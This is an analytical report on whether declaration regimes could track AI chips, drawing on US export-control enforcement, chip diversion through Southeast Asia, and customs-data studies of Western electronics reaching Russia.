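# What sanctions-evasion evidence says about whether declaration regimes can track AI chips

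## AI chips, declarations and the paper trail

A declaration regime for AI chips requires those who make, sell, ship or hold the chips to report where the chips are and who uses them, and has someone check the reports. No such regime covers the world's AI chips. Proposals for international agreements on AI often include one because the most capable AI models need very large numbers of these chips, so a government that knew where the chips were would have a fair idea of who could build such models. These proposals depend on whether states or companies required to declare their chips would do so truthfully and completely, which is an empirical question.

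Most of the evidence comes from export controls. Since October 2022 the United States has restricted sales of AI chips to China, and enforcement officials rely heavily on what sellers and buyers declare about the goods, the destination and the customer. Anyone who still wants to sell restricted chips into China has a strong financial reason to make a false declaration. Other evidence concerns ordinary electronics, which the US and its allies have tried to keep from Russia's weapons makers since Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022. In both cases the main offence is diversion, which means sending controlled goods to a user or place other than the one declared.

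### What an AI chip is

An AI chip here means a high-performance processor of the kind US export rules control, used to train or run AI models. The American company Nvidia designs most of them. Its H100, released in 2022, costs tens of thousands of dollars and is usually installed in a server with seven others.

AI chips differ so much in power that a bare count of them means little. Analysts therefore convert mixed stocks into H100-equivalents (H100e), the number of H100 chips with the same computing power. One common conversion uses total processing performance (TPP), the measure in the US rules. A chip's TPP is its peak speed in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. An H100 performs about 1,979 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers, so its TPP is about 15,800. Nvidia's H20, a weaker chip designed for the Chinese market,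 has a TPP of about 2,400 and counts as 0.15 H100e. TPP leaves out memory, which matters a great deal for running models, as opposed to training them. The H200 has the same TPP as the H100 and so counts as 1 H100e, although it has more and faster memory, and the H20 is worth more than 0.15 H100e for running models.

### From the foundry to the data centre

Nvidia sends its AI chip designs to TSMC, a foundry in Taiwan that makes chips for other companies. The first thing anyone declares about an AI chip is therefore who designed it, and even this can be false. Analysts believe that TSMC made processors for the Ascend 910C, an AI chip from the Chinese company Huawei, on an order from a customer that concealed Huawei's involvement.

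The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) is the part of the US Commerce Department that runs and enforces export controls on goods with civilian and military uses. In January 2025, its *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) tightened the checks at foundries. Foundries, and the companies that package finished chips, must now presume that certain advanced chips are controlled AI chips. In a later notice, BIS (2026) listed three ways to overcome the presumption, which depend on whether BIS has approved the designer or the packager, or whether the designer meets the criteria for an authorised designer. The rule also introduced reports on certain higher-risk customers, according to the trade newsletter Export Compliance Daily.

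*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) describes several routes a chip can take from there to its user. Some customers buy directly from Nvidia. Others buy from companies that build servers around the chips, such as Super Micro, Dell, Lenovo, Gigabyte and HPE, or through distributors and resellers. The few large distributors, mainly TD Synnex, Ingram Micro and Arrow Electronics, rarely sell to the final customer. They sell to many resellers, most of them small and spread around the world.

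Suppose an H100 takes the longest route. Nvidia sells it to a server builder, which fits it into a server and sells the server to a distributor. The distributor sells the server to a reseller, which sells it to a company that runs a data centre in Malaysia. That company may then rent the computing power to a customer who never touches the hardware. In export control, the end user is the party that will actually use the goods, rather than the buyers and agents along the way. By this point, identifying that party takes some work.

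Somebody makes a record at most of these steps. These are the main ones:

| Record | What it declares | Who makes or signs it | Who can normally see it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foundry's customer check | Who designed the chip | Foundry or packager | The foundry; BIS, for reported customers |
| Licence application, where the rules require a licence | Buyer, end user, quantity, purpose | Exporter | BIS and the agencies that review it |
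| End-use statement | Who will use the goods, where and for what | Buyer | Exporter; BIS during a review |
| Purchase order and commercial invoice | Buyer, seller, goods, price | Buyer and seller | Both parties; customs |
| Electronic export filing | Parties, goods, value, destination | Exporter or its freight forwarder | BIS, the US Census Bureau, US customs |
| Bill of lading (sea) or air waybill (air) | Contents of the shipment and the parties to it | Carrier or its agent | Shipper, carrier, recipient; customs |
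| Receiving log | What arrived, and how many | Warehouse or data centre | Its owner; an auditor who obtains access |

The export filing is the nearest thing to a central register. An exporter must submit it before the goods leave, and receives a transaction number as proof. Avellar and Grunewald note that the three US agencies with access do not publish the filings, for commercial and national-security reasons. The filing also covers only goods that leave the United States. A server shipped directly from a factory in Taiwan to a data centre in Malaysia is still subject to US export rules, but its customs records are in Taiwan and Malaysia.

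The Malaysian government cannot match those records to customers. On 1 December 2026 its trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, asked the US for the names of the companies that import advanced Nvidia chips. His officials lacked proper records of chip customers in the country, according to CNA's *Malaysia asks US for names of firms importing advanced Nvidia chips* (2026). "We don't even know who are importing these chips," he told parliament, in a speech also covered by The News International's *Malaysia asks US for Nvidia AI chip importers list* (2026). At the time Malaysia had 117 approved data-centre projects, and it had just ordered their operators not to do business with seven companies that the US had blacklisted over suspected diversion. In Singapore, the home affairs ministry has complained that the US Department of Justice and the FBI did little to help its investigations into the chip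 trade despite repeated requests, according to Garekar's *Singapore studying new US rules on AI chip exports* (Straits Times, 2026).

Another limitation is that nearly all of these records describe movements. BIS can add up the quantities in licence applications and export filings, but the total includes chips the customer has since sold, moved or scrapped. Avellar and Grunewald point out that the general US record-keeping rules do not include inventory logs. The exception is a small programme for data centres that BIS has vetted in advance, whose operators must keep such logs and report twice a year. An agreement under which states declared their chips would need an account of stocks from everyone, so today's paperwork is a poor model for it in this respect.

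### Who answers for a chip after resale

Under the Export Administration Regulations, the US export rules for these goods, Nvidia and the server builders are not responsible for what happens after a distributor or reseller sells the chips on, unless they had "knowledge" that the reseller meant to divert them. An exporter can have "knowledge" without being certain. BIS guidance requires exporters to ask questions when a transaction contains "red flags", such as a customer whose business does not fit the product. Exporters also may not protect themselves by avoiding relevant information.

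The foreign reseller is also liable. US officials say "the law follows the goods", and this holds however many times the goods change hands. Enforcement is harder. BIS can impose civil penalties on a foreign company on its own, but an arrest requires an indictment by the Department of Justice and then extradition. Tracing the chips through a foreign company's books requires access to those books and perhaps to the building, which Avellar and Grunewald consider impractical without formal cooperation between the governments.

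They conclude that nobody can feasibly follow the full trail of every chip. They propose instead that BIS, the exporter or an independent auditor take a random sample of chips and compare the documents at each step. Even then, the most practical use would be to confirm that US companies and their foreign subsidiaries are not selling directly to prohibited customers. The two authors rate the effectiveness of documentation checks as low, since documents can be forged and ownership can be obscured. Their reasoning implies that records are most reliable near the start of the chain, where a few large companies with a lot to lose keep them, and least reliable among the small resellers, where a smuggler can choose to buy.

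### False declarations and missing declarations

A declaration regime can fail in two ways. A declaration may be false, such as when it lists a chip at a data centre but the chip is somewhere else. Or nobody may have declared the chip at all, which leaves no record to check.

An inspector can expose a false declaration by visiting the declared site, though decoys can make this harder. In a 2026 indictment, US prosecutors alleged that smugglers had filled a site with non-working replica servers, with serial-number stickers, to stand in for equipment already on its way to China. Even so, the inspector knows from the declaration which building to visit, how many chips to expect and who signed it.

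None of this helps when a declaration is missing. As Avellar and Grunewald observe, inspectors can confirm that the right chips are at a site only if they have a record of which chips should be there. To detect undeclared chips, a regime has to start with the number of chips the foundries made and subtract those that holders have declared as held, exported or scrapped. The remainder is the number of chips unaccounted for. It doesn't show where they are or who failed to declare them, and it is only as accurate as the production figures. A foundry that makes chips for a concealed designer, as TSMC apparently did for Huawei, may record the production correctly and still leave the chips out of the category that regulators are counting.

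One failure often leads to the other. When a smuggler moves a declared server from Malaysia to China, the Malaysian declaration becomes false and China gains an undeclared server. Inspectors who checked only declared sites could find the empty racks in Malaysia without learning where the chips had gone. A false declaration usually requires someone to lie, but a declaration can be missing because the law did not require one. For several years, US law required little outside China.

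### The US rules that create today's declarations

An exporter that needs a licence must tell BIS in advance who will receive the goods and what they will be used for. Each time the US extends the licence requirement, exporters have to declare more of their shipments beforehand.

In October 2022, BIS issued the first rule on advanced chips and the equipment to make them, and required licences to export such chips to China. *Export Controls* (2024), a review by GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, lists military uses such as modelling nuclear explosions among the concerns behind the rule. Commerce put the rule into effect before the public comment period ended, to prevent stockpiling. Any future declaration regime would have the same problem with chips bought before it began.

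In October 2023, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) revised the controls. It kept the licence requirement for all of China, as the National Law Review explained at the time, and extended it to more countries, including Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates and Vietnam. It also added an ownership test. From 17 November 2023, a seller needed a licence for any buyer whose headquarters or ultimate parent company was in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo, even if the buyer itself was elsewhere, so a Malaysian subsidiary of a Chinese firm was now covered. To comply, a seller had to find out who owned its customer, and that information usually came from the customer.

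In April 2025, the US government began requiring a licence to sell Nvidia's H20 chip to China, and sales stopped. Four months later, the government agreed to allow sales in return for 15% of the revenue.

In January 2026, after President Trump had approved sales of the H200, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) stopped presuming that it would refuse licences to export such chips to China and began to judge applications case by case, under its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). The conditions, as printed in the Federal Register (2026), limit total shipments of a product to China and Macau to half of what US customers receive and require an independent laboratory to test the chips in the US before export. Most of the other conditions are promises. According to the law firm Morgan Lewis's *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips*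 (2026), the exporter must confirm that no banned end user will get access to the chips, including remotely and after the sale, and the Chinese recipient must screen its own customers. An exporter in California cannot directly observe who logs in to a data centre in China, so its confirmation largely repeats what the recipient has told it.

The AI Diffusion Rule had little direct effect but caused a lot of confusion. The outgoing Biden administration published it in January 2025, and it would have required licences for AI chips worldwide. The Trump administration announced on 13 May 2025 that it was rescinding the rule, and did not enforce it, but left the text in the regulations. *BIS Export Controls* (2026), from the law firm Miller & Chevalier, describes how the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had to remind exporters a year later that the earlier requirements still applied. The reminder,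 *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026), was dated 31 May and concerned the 2023 ownership test. By then Nvidia's best chips may have been going to subsidiaries of Chinese AI firms in places like Malaysia for almost a year, according to NTD's *US Takes Step to Halt Nvidia AI Chip Shipments to Chinese Firms* (2026). If so, some sellers may have shipped without a licence, believing they did not need one.

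### The rule of November 2026

The current rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), has been in force since 19 November 2026. It calls AI chips "advanced SI semiconductors" because Executive Order 14434 replaced the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence".

The rule requires a licence to send AI chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, or to transfer them within those countries. BIS chose the five because it sees a higher than normal risk of diversion there, and the Secretary of Commerce can add others. Companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in the United States are exempt if certain reports are filed. Whoever exports or transfers the chips must file them, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), written by the law firm Morrison Foerster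 for its clients. Garekar describes the result in Singapore as a two-tier system, with strict licensing for local and other non-American operators and an exemption for Amazon, Microsoft and Google. The difference matters less for tracking, because BIS should receive a licence application for a Singaporean buyer's chips and a report for an American buyer's, and both are declarations of a sort.

The rule also covers the rental of computing power. A licence is now required, anywhere in the world, if the seller knows that the chips are for a data centre that will provide more than 12,000,000 TPP of computing power to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China, Macau or another arms-embargoed country. At 15,800 TPP per H100, that is about 760 H100e. If a data centre bought its chips for a permitted purpose and later begins to serve Chinese customers above the threshold, its owner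 or operator needs a licence, even if it was not a party to the original export. Systems that recommend products or posts, such as those of online shops and social media companies, are exempt.

Before 19 November, two large categories of business needed no licence. One was the sale of AI chips to buyers in the five countries, provided the buyer had no parent in China or another embargoed country and the seller knew of no plan to divert the chips. A trader in Singapore who could pass as independent could buy the most advanced chips without an official reviewing the sale first. The other was remote access. BIS had taken the view in 2009, and again in 2014, that providing computing power through the cloud was not an export, according to the law firm Wiley in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). Chinese companies could therefore rent abroad the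 chips they could not import. How much of this was lawful is disputed, because the new rule contains assertions about past arrangements of this kind that the law firm Morrison Foerster calls contestable.

Sales to most other countries, including Japan, Germany and Taiwan, still need no licence unless the buyer's ownership or the intended use triggers one.

### Evasion as a test

Export controls provide evidence that paper designs and trials with volunteer companies don't, because they have been tested by people who could gain millions of dollars from deceiving regulators. They also use the same kinds of declaration that a wider regime would need, about who holds a chip, where it is and what it is for. Avellar and Grunewald argue on similar grounds that checks developed for export enforcement could be tried there first and later used in an international agreement on AI.

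A check that catches smugglers could still miss a government, although not every difference between the two makes a government harder to catch. Smugglers are private parties who must get past sellers, carriers and customs officers. A state that wanted to cheat on an agreement could give orders to its customs officers and have its data centres keep a second set of books. If it had its own chip industry, it might not need to smuggle anything, because it could leave part of the output undeclared.

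On the other hand, the present system is weaker than a serious agreement might be. BIS has a relatively small budget and outdated technology. The countries through which chips pass are being asked to enforce another country's law, and their willingness to do so is limited. On the day that Malaysia's trade minister asked for the list of importers, Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim said that his government would not accept conditions that kept Chinese investors out, as The News International reported. Parties to an agreement would have accepted a duty to keep and share records. Some recent failures may reflect poor funding and a lack of cooperation more than any inherent weakness of declarations.

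The evidence is also selective because it consists largely of cases that came to light. The detection rate, the share of all diversion that authorities or journalists learn about, is uncertain. The leakage rate, the share of controlled chips that reach forbidden users, is also uncertain, and it is meaningless unless one states which chips make up the total. Chinese firms had less reason to pay smugglers while they could lawfully rent computing power in Malaysia, so the amount of smuggling under those conditions may understate what a stricter regime would provoke.

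The Russian record needs a different correction, because AI chips ought to be much easier to track than the parts Russia's weapons makers want. Many of those parts are cheap, generic components that many manufacturers make in enormous numbers, and a useful quantity fits in a parcel. AI chips are expensive, carry serial numbers and come from very few factories, and large numbers of them are of little use without a data centre to power and cool them. If a check worked against the diversion of electronics to Russia, it has a good chance of working for AI chips, but its failure there would be weaker evidence that it would fail for AI chips too.

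## What customs records reveal about diverted electronics

When goods cross a border, the exporter normally declares them to customs in the country they leave, and the importer declares them in the country they enter. Each government publishes totals from these declarations. Economists have long compared one country's recorded exports with its partner's recorded imports, a method called mirror statistics, to study smuggling and the evasion of import duties. Since 2022, researchers have used this method and copies of Russia's own import records, sold by commercial vendors, to follow Western electronics into Russia.

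### Mirror statistics, step by step

The comparison is possible because customs offices share an international system of numbers, called HS codes, for classifying traded goods. The first six digits of a code mean the same thing almost everywhere. The first four, called the heading, describe a broad group such as men's shirts (6105), and the next two narrow it down, for instance to cotton shirts (610510). Countries can add further digits of their own.

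An analyst can check the trade from country A to country B by dividing B's recorded imports from A by A's recorded exports to B, for a given product code and period. If the ratio is 1, the records agree. If it is well below 1, some goods left A for B with no record of their arrival in B.

The ratio of reported imports to reported exports is rarely exactly 1, usually for innocent reasons. Exporting countries value goods at the point of departure, while importing countries add freight and insurance, which raises the ratio. Importing countries also tend to count more carefully, since they collect duty. Goods that leave in December may arrive in January, so the two countries record them in different years. When a trader in a third country buys goods from country A and resells them to country B, A may list the third country as the destination while B lists A as the origin. Two customs offices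 may also put the same machine under different codes, so that it looks missing under one and surplus under the other.

Analysts can use annual totals to reduce the timing problem and broader codes to reduce misclassification. But they separate evasion from other causes mainly by looking for a change when sanctions begin, since causes such as freight costs were already present. Innocent explanations become much less likely if the ratio falls at that point, falls only for the suspected countries, and falls most for the sanctioned goods.

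Here is an invented example. Country A imposes sanctions on a neighbour of country B. The sanctions cover electronics but not furniture.

| Invented figures | Exports to B, recorded by A | Imports from A, recorded by B | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electronics, year before sanctions | $100 million | $105 million | 1.05 |
| Electronics, year after | $200 million | $126 million | 0.63 |
| Furniture, year before | $40 million | $42 million | 1.05 |
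| Furniture, year after | $50 million | $50 million | 1.00 |

Before the sanctions, freight and insurance added 5% to the value of both kinds of goods. If that ratio had held, B would have recorded $210 million of electronics in the second year, so $84 million appears to be missing. But furniture's ratio also fell, to 1.00, perhaps because lorries had to take longer routes and some arrived after the end of the year. Applying that ratio to electronics gives an expected figure of $200 million and a shortfall of $74 million, which is the better estimate of diversion. This estimate doesn't show where the goods went, and it leaves out any electronics that reached B, cleared customs there, and then crossed the border to the neighbour under sanctions.

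*Lost in transit and other ways of working around trade sanctions* (Chupilkin, Javorcik and Plekhanov, 2024) makes this kind of comparison for exports from the EU and the UK to Armenia, Kazakhstan and Kyrgyzstan. All three belong to a customs union with Russia, and goods bound for them often travel through Russian territory. From 2017 to 2021, recorded exports and imports of a typical product nearly matched. The ratio of imports to exports fell by more than 40 percentage points in 2022 and fell further in 2023. In each of those two years, more than $2 billion of recorded exports did not appear in import records. For other neutral countries bordering the customs union, the drop was only about 6%, plausibly because goods leaving the union are recorded at its outer border.

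The three economists also found that the ratio fell by about 30% more for industrial goods under sanctions than for goods not under sanctions, and by about 18% more for dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military uses. Goods not under sanctions went missing too. Many Western companies had voluntarily stopped selling to Russia, which may have given Russian buyers a reason to obtain ordinary products the same way.

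They also looked for misclassification. Dental X-ray machines, for example, were free of EU sanctions but non-medical X-ray machines were not, so an exporter might have been tempted to declare a non-medical machine as a dental one. They found no indication that misclassification was important overall. In February 2023 the EU restricted the transit of dual-use goods through Russia, and the gap for those goods then widened more slowly, or narrowed. The timing suggests the restriction had some effect, although the US was also increasing its threats against intermediaries.

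The missing goods made up around half of the abnormal rise in exports to the three countries. The rest appeared in their import records, so a mirror comparison alone would have shown no discrepancy. Trade through these countries was also not the main route into Russia. The whole increase in trade with them equalled only about 10% of the fall in direct EU and British exports of sanctioned goods.

The size of a gap between recorded exports and imports can mislead without a comparison to earlier years. According to the investigative outlet IStories (2024), the EU shipped more than $14 billion of machinery, electrical equipment and vehicles to nine of Russia's neighbours in 2023, but those countries recorded just under $9 billion arriving. The missing $5 billion was about twice the 2021 gap, but trade had more than doubled, so the missing share fell from about two-fifths to a little over a third.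 Some of this gap clearly had causes older than the sanctions. Two of the nine countries, Tajikistan and Turkmenistan, don't publish detailed import data, as Chupilkin and colleagues point out.

The partner countries may also misreport their figures deliberately. SOC ACE (2023), a research programme on organised crime and corruption, compared trade records for Russia, Georgia and Kazakhstan and concluded that countries in the region often conceal their real trade flows to avoid appearing to support Russia.

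### The Common High Priority List as a measuring tool

To measure the diversion of electronics, researchers have to decide which customs codes to count. Most now use the Common High Priority List, which consists of 50 six-digit HS codes for the goods that the US and its allies judge Russia's weapons makers need most. The list has six tiers. Tier 1 consists of four codes for integrated circuits (processors, memories, amplifiers and others), which few companies produce and which Russia cannot make itself in the quality it needs. The lower tiers include radio and navigation equipment, simpler electronic parts, bearings, optical components, and the machines for making and testing electronics.

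Customs offices everywhere use the same six-digit codes, so researchers can add up figures from dozens of countries. But it is hard to tell from a code what a chip is for. One kind of programmable chip on the list is used in missiles and drones, but also in fire alarms and internet modems. A total for the list therefore measures the supply of militarily useful goods, not how many parts reached arms factories. The list also grew from 45 codes in September 2023 to 50 in February 2024, so totals from different studies don't always cover the same goods.

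Dollar totals also mix quantity with price. By 2024 the value of Chinese ball bearings imported into Russia was 76% higher than in 2021, but the volume was 13% lower, according to research described in Ukrinform's *China raises prices on military-related exports to Russia due to sanctions*. Someone who saw only the dollar figure would have concluded that the controls had failed completely.

### What Russia's import records showed

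The last official Russian trade series covered January 2022, according to S&P Global's *Navigating sanctions evasion* (2024). Russian customs officers kept recording each import, however, and vendors obtained and sold copies of the records. *Decision to leave* (Chupilkin, Javorcik and colleagues, 2024) used a set with around 12 million records for 2022 alone, from more than 74,000 importing firms. Each record gives the HS code, trademark, value, quantity or weight, seller, recipient and invoice currency. The records are much more detailed than published trade statistics, which don't name companies.

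Reuters' *The supply chain that keeps tech flowing to Russia* (2022), a joint investigation with the British defence think tank RUSI, used records from three vendors to show that at least $2.6 billion of computer and other electronic components entered Russia in the seven months to 31 October 2022. Five Western companies whose chips had been found in Russian weapons made at least $777 million of these components. For these companies' products, the reporters excluded shipments from the first five weeks after the invasion, because the goods might already have been in transit. Intel announced on 3 March that it was suspending all shipments to Russia, but at least $457 million of its products arrived between April and October.

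The US Commerce Department told Reuters that Russia's access to semiconductors had fallen by nearly 70%, but the declared value of semiconductor imports in the Russian records had risen sharply. The department replied that it had analysed different data.

*How (and How Many) Western Chips are Getting to Russia* (Kossek and Stewart, 2024) compares the exports of Tier 1 chips reported by Russia's trading partners with the imports in Russian records. The partners reported about $80–100 million a month before 2022, and between a third and half of that in 2022 and 2023. Russian records showed imports rising over the same period. They had usually been between $50 million and $150 million a month in early 2020 and 2021, but reached almost $300 million in December 2022. They levelled off at about $200 million a month in the first half of 2023 and came close to $300 million again in December 2023.

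The total weight of the imports fell slightly, so part of that rise was inflation in the price of smuggled chips. Even so, a government with only its partners' statistics would have been wrong about whether the trade was growing or shrinking, at least in dollars.

Other studies of Russian records also found a recovery. *Challenges of Export Controls Enforcement* (Bilousova, Hilgenstock and colleagues, 2024), produced with the KSE Institute at the Kyiv School of Economics, found that imports of high-priority goods fell from an average of $1.04 billion a month before the controls to $565 million between March and July 2022. In the first ten months of 2023 they averaged $932 million, only 10% below the level before the controls. Imports on a broader list of components, which included car parts, were still 29% below it.

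The largest journalistic study, the New York Times's *The illicit flow of technology to Russia* (Krolik and Mozur, 2024), compared customs data on nearly 800,000 shipments of restricted electronics since mid-2021 with company registers, sanctions lists and website registration records. It counted nearly $4 billion of restricted chips from more than 6,000 companies since the invasion. In the last three months of 2023, Russia imported almost as many critical chips as in the same months of 2021. The 2021 baseline was probably high, since Russian importers appear to have been stockpiling late that year.

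The recovery looks less complete across a wider range of goods. In *Decision to leave*, Chupilkin and colleagues estimated that by 2023 intermediaries had replaced only about a fifth of the lost direct trade in Western-branded industrial and dual-use goods. Russian buyers had made up another 23–40% of the fall by switching to brands from neutral countries. The difference is probably due to the goods themselves. A heavy machine tool is harder to pass through three trading companies than microchips, which Kossek and Stewart note are small and therefore cheap to resell and easy to carry across borders.

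The Russian records also revealed how little a country could learn by watching its own border. Bilousova and her colleagues traced the high-priority goods Russia imported between January and October 2023 through each stage of the supply chain. They calculated how much of the trade, by value, involved the countries that had imposed export controls:

| Stage | Share in countries with export controls |
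|---|---|
| Headquarters of the company whose product it was | 43.9% |
| Place of manufacture | 20.9% |
| Location of the final seller | 9.7% |
| Country from which the goods left for Russia | 4.8% |

Export statistics from those countries to Russia would have captured only the last row of the table. By that measure the embargo was almost complete, but more than two-fifths of the goods were products of companies based in the countries enforcing it. Most of the goods were shipped to Russia from mainland China, Hong Kong, Turkey or the UAE.

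Even transaction records often left out the precise type of component, and they couldn't show what happened to it after it entered Russia. Arms makers seldom appeared as buyers. The country field was also unreliable. In some data sets, recorded imports from Hong Kong dropped sharply in March 2023, and imports from Malaysia, Taiwan, Vietnam, the United States and Thailand took their place. When Kossek and Stewart checked the suppliers' locations, they found companies in Hong Kong still supplied almost all of these shipments.

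Carriers' documents can fill part of this gap because they can show where goods originated, which Turkey's export total alone does not. S&P Global compared bills of lading for priority-list goods shipped from Turkey to Russia. In 2023, only half of the goods originated in Turkey, down from 71% the year before. A third came from EU member states, and Germany alone accounted for 15%.

### Why the method worked, and why the trade continued

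The studies worked largely because Russian importers had little reason to deceive Russian customs. Buying American chips broke American law but not Russian law, and the Russian government wanted the goods to arrive. The importers needed customs clearance, and a false description could have caused them trouble at home. The deception took place earlier in the supply chain, when buyers misled manufacturers and Western authorities about where the chips were going. Once vendors had sold the Russian records, anyone could compare them with what the buyers had said.

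The Russian customs data was available mostly by luck. No agreement obliged Russia to share it, and Western governments had no right to inspect it. An evader with better control over its customs service would not have provided the evidence.

The findings were also published after the goods had been delivered. Reuters published its study about six weeks after the last shipments it covered, which is fast for work of this kind. The New York Times study appeared in July 2024, but its comparison of quarterly imports ended with December 2023, so the chips could already have been in missiles when it was published.

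Identifying the buyers did not reliably cut them off either. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Chinese Export of Restricted High Priority Battlefield Items to Russia* examined more than 295,000 trade records from May 2022 to the end of 2023 and found $1.5 billion of Tier 1 goods shipped by Chinese companies to Russia. Of the 50 largest Russian importers, 15 were eventually sanctioned, six of them only after the period in the data. Of the other nine, two stopped importing restricted goods after the US sanctioned them, and seven kept buying from Chinese companies, for a total of more than $35 million. The US sanctioned one of the seven, SMT-Ailogik, in May 2023, and it did more than $5 million of business between June and October.

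The records still helped enforcement officials identify the most important companies. Kossek and Stewart report that the US Treasury had sanctioned most of the biggest suppliers by August 2024, but new trading companies, often in Hong Kong, kept replacing them. Transshipment, or shipping goods through an intermediary country, fell on some routes in 2024 after the US threatened the banks involved.

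The customs records available to researchers became incomplete after 2023. The Insider's *Covering their trail* (2025) reported that about 180 categories of electronics and industrial goods had disappeared from the Russian customs database for 2025, which listed no imports of integrated circuits, routers, video cameras or navigation devices.

To check whether false labels had caused this, The Insider looked at companies that had previously imported only one type of product, such as chips. If they had begun to declare chips as something else, their turnover would have moved to a different code. Instead, the companies vanished from the customs data, though tax records did not indicate that they had closed or shrunk. The categories also disappeared at the same time, around the end of 2024. The most plausible explanation is that someone in the customs service stopped entering these shipments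 in the central database.

*Hong Kong and Sanctions Evasion* (2025), by the Ukrainian think tank StateWatch, found 55 Hong Kong companies that had supplied Russia with at least $55 million of Western high-priority goods between January 2024 and February 2025. The earlier KSE figures imply that sellers in Hong Kong supplied about $2.7 billion of high-priority goods in just ten months of 2023. These figures do not show that Hong Kong's trade collapsed, because the two studies define the trade differently and StateWatch notes that the amount of Russian data is shrinking.

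Russia's government evidently thought the deletions worthwhile, even though its own economists and planners lost the data too. A state that secretly broke an agreement on AI chips would face the same choice.

### The evidence from 2025 and 2026

Without complete Russian records, researchers have gone back to using the exports that Russia's trading partners report. *Russian CHP Imports Tracker* (Risinger, Talalaievskyi and Hilgenstock, 2026) began a quarterly series for the KSE Institute. Countries that report usable data, some of them late, account for about 97–98% of Russia's total imports, but the missing countries matter more for smuggling than for trade as a whole. The UAE publishes no product-level figures, and when the first edition appeared in April 2026, Kazakhstan's data ended in February 2024.

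The researchers also compared partner reports with older Russian transaction records. They found far more underreporting than freight costs could explain, and China and Hong Kong were two important sources of the difference. *Decision to leave* reports that the two kinds of data had agreed closely for Russia's trade as a whole. Records that match for ordinary goods but diverge for sensitive ones suggest deliberate omission rather than sloppy bookkeeping.

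The second edition of *Russian CHP Imports Tracker* (Risinger and Hilgenstock, 2026) reported that the value of Russia's imports of high-priority goods had fallen by more than half for an extended period. China's share had risen from 25–30% before the war to about 75%. According to the Warsaw think tank OSW, China's customs data show $1.9 billion of such exports to Russia in the first half of 2025, about 7% less than a year earlier.

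Two years earlier, the KSE Institute had put the fall at only 10%. The periods and lists differ somewhat, but the largest difference is that the earlier study used Russian import records, while the later ones use trading partners' export reports. The authors say their new method systematically undercounts evasion, so the real fall is probably less than half, though nobody outside Russia can now determine by how much.

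Prices offer some independent evidence that the controls had an effect. Risinger and Hilgenstock calculate that in 2025 Russia paid China a premium of about 300% on high-priority goods, or about four times what China's other customers paid. When they compared prices from all of Russia's suppliers with the world market, the premium was below 50% for most of the war. They warn that such results depend heavily on how one treats extreme values and mixed units, and that the overall premium seems to have declined recently.

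Partner data also lack detail. *Watching Trade from Space* (2026), a study that measures sea trade from satellite images, found that no partner record gives the Russian port where goods arrived. Only a third of the value recorded after Russia stopped publishing came from partners that report the mode of transport, and China, South Korea and Japan were not among them. Where partner data existed, they were consistent with the satellite evidence that trade had shifted to Russia's Pacific side. Such data can confirm a broad change of route, but they are not enough for an official to identify which shipment to stop.

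The tracker also could not separate re-exports to Russia from lawful trade in Hong Kong, the UAE or Turkey, because those places import so many of the same goods for other purposes. The problem is even greater for China. This weakness matters for AI chips because a sudden increase in electronics imports that stands out in Kyrgyzstan, which normally buys so few, would hardly change the totals of a major trading hub.

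### Looking for AI chips in trade data

The known routes for smuggling AI chips run mainly through large hubs such as Malaysia and Singapore. The first difficulty is finding the chips in the trade statistics. Nvidia's AI servers usually travel under HS code 8471.50 and its separate accelerators and graphics cards under 8473.30, according to TrendForce (2025), a market research firm. The Taiwanese trade agency whose figures it discusses gives only totals for the four-digit headings, and heading 8471 covers everything from cheap laptops to the most expensive AI servers.

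A chip's customs code also changes as it is built into other products. A bare processor is an integrated circuit under 8542.31. It becomes a computer part when a manufacturer mounts it on a circuit board, and part of a computer when a server builder installs the board. An analyst who follows only one code will see goods disappear when they move to the next stage of assembly, even if nobody has diverted them.

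In 2025 several reports on trade between Taiwan and Malaysia had these limits. Tom's Hardware's *Massive 366 percent chip shipment surge to Malaysia* described a steep rise in Taiwan's exports of computer systems to Malaysia in December 2023, shortly after the US extended its chip controls. Its later *GPU imports to Malaysia surge by 3,400% in 2025* (2025) reported that in April 2025 Malaysia imported $2.74 billion of GPUs, the type of processor Nvidia makes. The figure came from a social media user's reading of Taiwanese data.

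The label was probably wrong, because separate graphics cards and accelerators count as computer parts, and Taiwan exported only about $61 million of all computer parts to Malaysia in March 2025. The April total of $2.74 billion must have been mostly complete computers, which would include laptops and ordinary servers. AI servers may well have caused most of the increase because they are so expensive. But Malaysia was building data centres on a large scale at the time, and lawful purchases for those would have produced the same pattern. The data support the claim that far more computing equipment was going to Malaysia after the US restrictions, but they can't show who bought it, how much was for AI, or whether it stayed there.

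A proper mirror comparison between Taiwan and Malaysia wouldn't settle the matter either. If a smuggler's servers clear customs in Malaysia before moving on to China, the Taiwanese and Malaysian records will agree. The discrepancy would have to appear between Malaysia's records and China's. But if the smuggler declares neither the export from Malaysia nor the import into China, both countries will record zero and those figures will match too. Mirror statistics can reveal a false declaration only if someone else has recorded the trade accurately. Importers did so in Russia's case, but AI chips that enter China without a declaration leave no import record for a vendor to sell.

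Sales figures are a poor substitute for customs records, because companies routinely place orders in one country for delivery in another. Nvidia classified about 18% of its revenue for the financial year ending in January 2025 under Singapore, where it billed the customers, but less than 2% of its revenue came from goods shipped there. Comparing Nvidia's Singapore revenue with Singapore's imports would therefore show a large gap with a mostly innocent explanation. The Russian records show the same pattern. Sellers in Hong Kong accounted for about 31% of the high-priority goods in the first ten months of 2023, but only about 23% of the goods left from Hong Kong.

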